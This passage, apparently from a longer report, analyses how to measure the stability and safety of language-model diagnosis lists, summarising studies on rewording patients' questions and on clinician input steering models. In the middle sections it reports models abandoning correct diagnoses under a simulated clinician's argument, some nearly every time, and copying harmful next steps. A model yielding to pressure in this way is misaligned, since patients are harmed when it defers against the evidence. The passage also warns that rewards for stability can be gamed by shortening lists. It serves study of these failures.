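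Stability does limit how much safety can change. If two lists of k diagnoses share s of them, and the reference contains n dangerous diagnoses, then

difference in the share of dangerous diagnoses covered ≤ (k − s) / n

If two five-diagnosis lists share four diagnoses and the reference contains three dangerous ones, the fractions of dangerous diagnoses they cover differ by at most one third. If the lists are identical, the difference is zero, whether they cover all the dangerous diagnoses or none.

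Checking a list against a reference alone can also miss a harmful change. If rewording the input replaces dissection with a collapsed lung, and the reference contains both, coverage stays the same, even though the new list is much worse for a patient with a dissection.

### Rewriting patients' questions in neutral language

*Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) compared lists of diagnoses with a reference before and after an input change. The questions came from patients on HealthCareMagic, an online consultation site. A language model screened the first 20,000 exchanges in a public collection and kept the 2,697 in which the patient clearly asked for a diagnosis.

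To build the reference, a language model sorted the facts in each question into demographics, symptoms and objective findings. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 worked from this summary instead of the patient's own words, and each proposed three sets:

- The plausible set, P, contains up to ten diagnoses that fit the facts.
- The highly likely set, H, contains the leading candidates, usually one to three.
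- The safety-critical set, S, contains plausible conditions that are dangerous or urgent enough for a clinician to want to rule them out, usually no more than three.

A diagnosis entered a set if at least two of the three models put it there. H and S are both subsets of P, and they can overlap. For a list D, the measures are

plausibility = (diagnoses in D that match one in P) / (diagnoses in D)

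H-coverage = (diagnoses in H that match one in D) / (diagnoses in H)

S-coverage = (diagnoses in S that match one in D) / (diagnoses in S)

A fourth measure, breadth, is the number of diagnoses in D. Another language model decides which names match.

The chest-pain lists show how these measures differ from overlap. Suppose clinicians consider all eight diagnoses in the example plausible, acute coronary syndrome highly likely, and the usual three dangerous.

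| | Plausibility | H-coverage | S-coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| List B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| List C | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| List D | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Acute coronary syndrome alone | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

List B loses no points on any of the three measures. The last row shows why plausibility is a poor guide to safety, because a list with a single safe guess on it gets the maximum score.

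Li, Sanchez and colleagues changed the input using a method they call prompt neutralisation. A language model rewrote each question as a short third-person case description, leaving out expressions of fear, irrelevant personal details and requests for anything except a diagnosis. Another model call checked that the rewrite kept the clinical facts. Five models then answered each version of every question five times, at a temperature of 0.7. In the table, each arrow runs from the patients' own wording to the neutral version.

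| Model | Breadth | Plausibility (%) | H-coverage (%) | S-coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.53 → 3.76 | 84.4 → 86.6 | 64.0 → 51.2 | 32.6 → 26.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.48 → 3.42 | 78.1 → 87.9 | 74.3 → 50.8 | 44.3 → 25.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.62 → 3.58 | 82.6 → 84.2 | 67.9 → 54.5 | 34.0 → 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4.63 → 3.50 | 84.1 → 86.5 | 65.5 → 50.1 | 33.3 → 26.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.73 → 3.55 | 80.9 → 82.9 | 65.2 → 47.0 | 27.4 → 24.9 |
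| Doctors on the site | 2.18 | 83.4 | 41.3 | 16.7 |

All five models' lists became shorter and more plausible, but covered fewer of the likely diagnoses and fewer of the dangerous ones. GPT-5-mini changed most. The number of plausible diagnoses on its average list, estimated by multiplying breadth by plausibility, fell from roughly 5.8 to 3.0. Its plausibility percentage rose because the number of implausible diagnoses fell by a larger proportion, from about 1.6 to 0.4.

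Replacing the patients' own wording with neutral wording also reduced the share of answers that acknowledged the diagnosis was uncertain for lack of information, from 59–95% to 14–23%. The share of diagnoses that came with an unsupported claim about the patient rose from 24–48% to 70–77%. These two changes suggest less cautious behaviour, although Li, Sanchez and colleagues describe it as more cautious.

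It's less clear that neutral language was the cause. Each rewritten question had to end with "What is the most likely diagnosis?", and the instructions forbade asking for a list of possibilities. A shorter list is arguably what a user asking that question wants. When the researchers neutralised only the content, such as irrelevant details and the patient's own guesses, the results hardly changed. Changing the format or the tone had larger effects. The format changes are the most likely to alter how many diagnoses the question appears to request, so a fairer test would end both versions with the same request.

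A hospital could use the rewriting from this experiment to make its lists more stable. If software turned every doctor's notes into one standard summary, two wordings of a case would reach the model as almost the same text, and the lists would differ by little more than run-to-run variation. Li, Sanchez and colleagues didn't measure how much the lists agreed. But if the software also shortened the lists as theirs did, the lists would become more stable while including fewer dangerous diagnoses, and a stability score wouldn't measure that loss.

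The doctors' results are a reason not to equate coverage with safety. Their replies covered only 16.7% of the dangerous diagnoses, less than any model's lists. Li, Sanchez and colleagues suggest this is because doctors name a few leading possibilities and leave the rest unsaid. Doctors can also send a patient to hospital without naming the disease they are worried about, and S-coverage does not count such referrals.

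### What the reference left out

Two clinicians independently checked the reference sets for 50 of the questions, marking diagnoses to remove and adding any that they thought were missing.

| Set | Wrong entry: both clinicians | Wrong entry: at least one | Missing entry: both clinicians | Missing entry: at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly likely | 8% | 20% | 4% | 40% |
| Plausible | 6% | 46% | 18% | 66% |
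| Safety-critical | 2% | 16% | 20% | 56% |

Few of the dangerous diagnoses in the reference were wrong, but others were missing. Both clinicians found at least one missing in 20% of the questions, and at least one clinician did in 56%.

Even the 20% overstates how far the two clinicians agreed, because it counts every question in which both added something to the safety-critical set, whether or not they added the same thing. The paper also reports an average of 0.02 agreed additions per question, or one diagnosis across all 50 questions. In the other nine questions where both clinicians made additions, they apparently added different diseases.

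Li, Sanchez and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the questions, which are often too vague to support a firm list, and they regard the check as broadly supporting the reference. That seems fair for comparing two wordings, since both were scored against the same reference and its gaps can't by themselves explain why coverage fell. The absolute figures are much weaker. GPT-4.1-mini covers 33% of the dangerous diagnoses in the reference, but more often than not at least one of two clinicians would have added to that set.

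The researchers also tried telling the models to consider dangerous conditions. S-coverage rose, but GPT-4.1-mini's lists for the neutral questions grew from an average of 3.76 diagnoses to 8.42. The researchers considered such long lists impractical and dropped the instruction. They don't report how much coverage rose, so readers can't judge whether the gain justified the extra 4.66 diagnoses. With a fixed limit of five, the added emergencies would have had to replace other diagnoses.

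### Showing the model a doctor's opinion

Doctors often have a diagnosis in mind when they consult a model, and telling the model about it also changes the input. Whether the list should change depends on whether the doctor is right. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models in 21 variants. The variants differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering.

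Each variant produced a ranked list of three to seven diagnoses and a list of next steps, 20 times under each of three conditions:

1. The model saw only the case.
2. It also saw an expert's possible diagnoses, including the correct one, and sensible next steps.
3. It saw misleading input instead. The researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the expert's list and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

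The model's answers moved towards the clinician's, even though its instructions were to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. For the median variant, the share of runs in which the model's list contained at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

After expert input, the correct diagnosis appeared on the list more often in all 21 variants, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. After misleading input, it appeared an average of 5.4 points less often, and the fall was statistically significant in 14 variants. A model that ignored the clinician's input would have been perfectly stable and avoided this loss, but it would also have missed the gain from expert input.

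Those averages favor a model that follows the expert's list, but they overstate the benefit. When the models gained, the correct diagnosis was already on that list, so a model that copied it gave the doctor no new information. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate copying from better reasoning. The loss occurs when the doctor has overlooked the disease, which is when a second opinion matters most. In that situation, GPT-4o's inclusion of the correct diagnosis fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning, the more stable model, showed no loss and so was also safer.

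The researchers also gave GPT-4o the unedited opinions of real clinicians from an earlier trial. In one of the trial's six cases, the model included the correct diagnosis in 90% of runs on its own, but in only 2% after it saw lists from clinicians who had missed it. In three other cases, lists that lacked the correct diagnosis had no effect, so an average over the cases would have made the problem look moderate.

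Lopez and colleagues then tested how models respond to an argument. They asked each model to pick a final diagnosis from its list. A simulated clinician then argued against its choice, proposing the right diagnosis if the model had picked a wrong one and a plausible alternative if it had picked the right one.

| Model | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
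| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-80B, instruct version | 94% | 75% |
| Qwen3-80B, thinking version | 12% | 7% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

The thinking version of Qwen3 is among the most stable models in the table, yet it kept its wrong diagnosis 88% of the time when someone argued for the right one. GPT-4o changed its diagnosis after almost any argument. GPT-5 without reasoning had the largest gap between useful and harmful changes, about 41 points. With reasoning, the gap shrank to about 20 points because the model rejected more good arguments as well as more bad ones. The gap is only a rough guide, since the two columns come from different runs and the cases a model first gets wrong are probably harder. Still, a model chosen for making the fewest changes would seldom correct its own mistakes.

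### Harmful next steps

Clinicians judged how dangerous the misleading advice was by grading each next step on a World Health Organization scale for patient harm, with tiers of none, mild, moderate, severe and death. The researchers removed 13 steps graded as harmless, leaving 246. A second clinician graded 114 of the steps and chose the same tier 78% of the time.

These tiers grade actions, such as an unnecessary procedure or a delayed treatment. They don't measure the danger of leaving a disease off a list, so they can't serve as weights in a harm-weighted stability score.

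The models repeated many of the harmful steps. The table shows the share of these steps in each tier that appeared in a model's answers after misleading input, averaged over the 21 variants.

| Harm tier | In at least one of 20 runs | In more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

Lopez and colleagues propose running the model many times and keeping only the steps that appear in most runs. By their figures, this removes 58% to 84% of the harmful steps, depending on the tier. These figures overstate the benefit for a doctor who would otherwise run the model once. A step with a 5% chance of appearing in any one run has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs, so the middle column includes many steps that such a doctor would rarely see.

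The rule also has a cost, since it discards 20.5% of the helpful steps that the expert had suggested. Nor does it help much with the models that copy most reliably. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B repeated about 30% and 33% of the steps in the death tier in most of their runs, so those steps would pass the filter. (The tier seems to contain only 27 steps, judging by the percentages, so each one counts for nearly four points.)

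Applying the same filter to diagnoses would be riskier. Removing next steps that appear inconsistently tends to make the advice safer because a harmful step does damage when it is listed. With diagnoses, the filter can delete a cannot-miss condition whose presence on the list protects the patient, as happened to dissection in the earlier example of merged lists.

### Stability where no reference exists

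One argument for measuring stability is that it requires only the model and the notes, so a hospital could check it for every patient when the doctor asks for a list. At that point, nobody knows what the patient has, so there is no reference to compare the list with. Clinicians can prepare reference sets for a few hundred test cases but not for every patient, and the sets that language models built for *Green Shielding* had gaps.

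This is a good argument for measuring stability, provided that one reads the result in the right direction. Suppose that two versions of the notes mean the same thing, and that dissection either belongs on this patient's list or doesn't. If m is the share of all the lists, from both versions together, that include dissection, then

share of lists that are wrong about dissection ≥ min(m, 1 − m)

In an earlier example, dissection appeared on three of four lists for the original notes and one of four for the altered notes, so m is 0.5. If the alteration only reworded the notes, we can tell without a reference answer that four of the eight lists are wrong about dissection, because it should appear on either all of them or none.

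Perfect stability doesn't rule out errors. If dissection appears on all the lists or on none, the lower limit on the error rate is 0, but the true rate could be 0 or 100%. Inferring errors from instability also works only for diagnoses that clearly belong on the list or clearly don't. Costochondritis and muscle strain are both reasonable choices for fourth place, so a model that alternates between them may not be making a mistake.

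A hospital could run a few rewordings of the input in the background and show the doctor any cannot-miss diagnosis that appears on some of the resulting lists but not others. This warning would be useful even if the model's overall stability score were high. Rewarding developers for higher stability scores is riskier, because some of the easiest ways to raise the score are to shorten the lists or use stock ones.

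### A study that would test the link

None of these experiments shows what happens to patients. Lopez and colleagues note that they didn't measure how the models' answers affect doctors' decisions, and Li, Sanchez and colleagues scored lists that no doctor acted on. To test this directly, researchers would give clinicians the lists from before and after an input change and record what they did. A search of one preprint archive found no such study, though a medical journal may have published one.

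The simplest version would use past cases with a confirmed diagnosis. For a patient who turned out to have a dissection, the researchers would randomly assign each doctor to see the original chest-pain list or list B, C or D. No doctor would see the same case twice. The researchers would record whether each doctor ordered the scan that reveals a dissection, how long that took, whether they missed the condition, and how many unnecessary tests they ordered. Other cases would involve patients with acute coronary syndrome or only a sore chest wall.

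This design would also test the measures against one another. Top-5 overlap gives B, C and D the same score, so if it tracks safety, all three should do about equal harm. If average overlap tracks safety, C should do the least harm. If harm-weighted loss does, B should do the least harm, and D should do more than C. If doctors think of a heart attack whatever the list contains, D might do little harm, and the weights would need to change.

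Suppose that 90% of doctors order the scan after seeing the original list and 80% do so after seeing list C. A study would need about 200 readings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and somewhat more if each doctor reads several cases. In a working hospital, if one chest-pain patient in a thousand had a dissection, each group would need 200,000 patients to include 200 with dissections. It would also be unethical to give doctors there a list that the researchers knew had lost a dangerous diagnosis.

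*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes trials that randomise doctors or whole institutions, and the difficulty of choosing what to measure in them. Outcomes such as death matter most, but many things besides the model affect them. Outcomes closer to the model's advice are easier to attribute to it but matter less to patients. Delay before the decisive test is a reasonable compromise, because the list can plausibly affect it and hours matter in a dissection.

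A hospital could instead record the stability of every list and check whether patients with unstable lists fared worse. They probably would, but without random assignment, the reason could be that difficult cases produce both unstable lists and late diagnoses, even if no doctor reads the lists.

Such a trial should also test what doctors do when they know how stable a list is. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects when doctors have help from a model. A doctor who learns that a list stayed the same through ten rewordings might trust it more, even if it left out dissection all ten times. One group of doctors should therefore see the list with its stability score, and another group the list alone.
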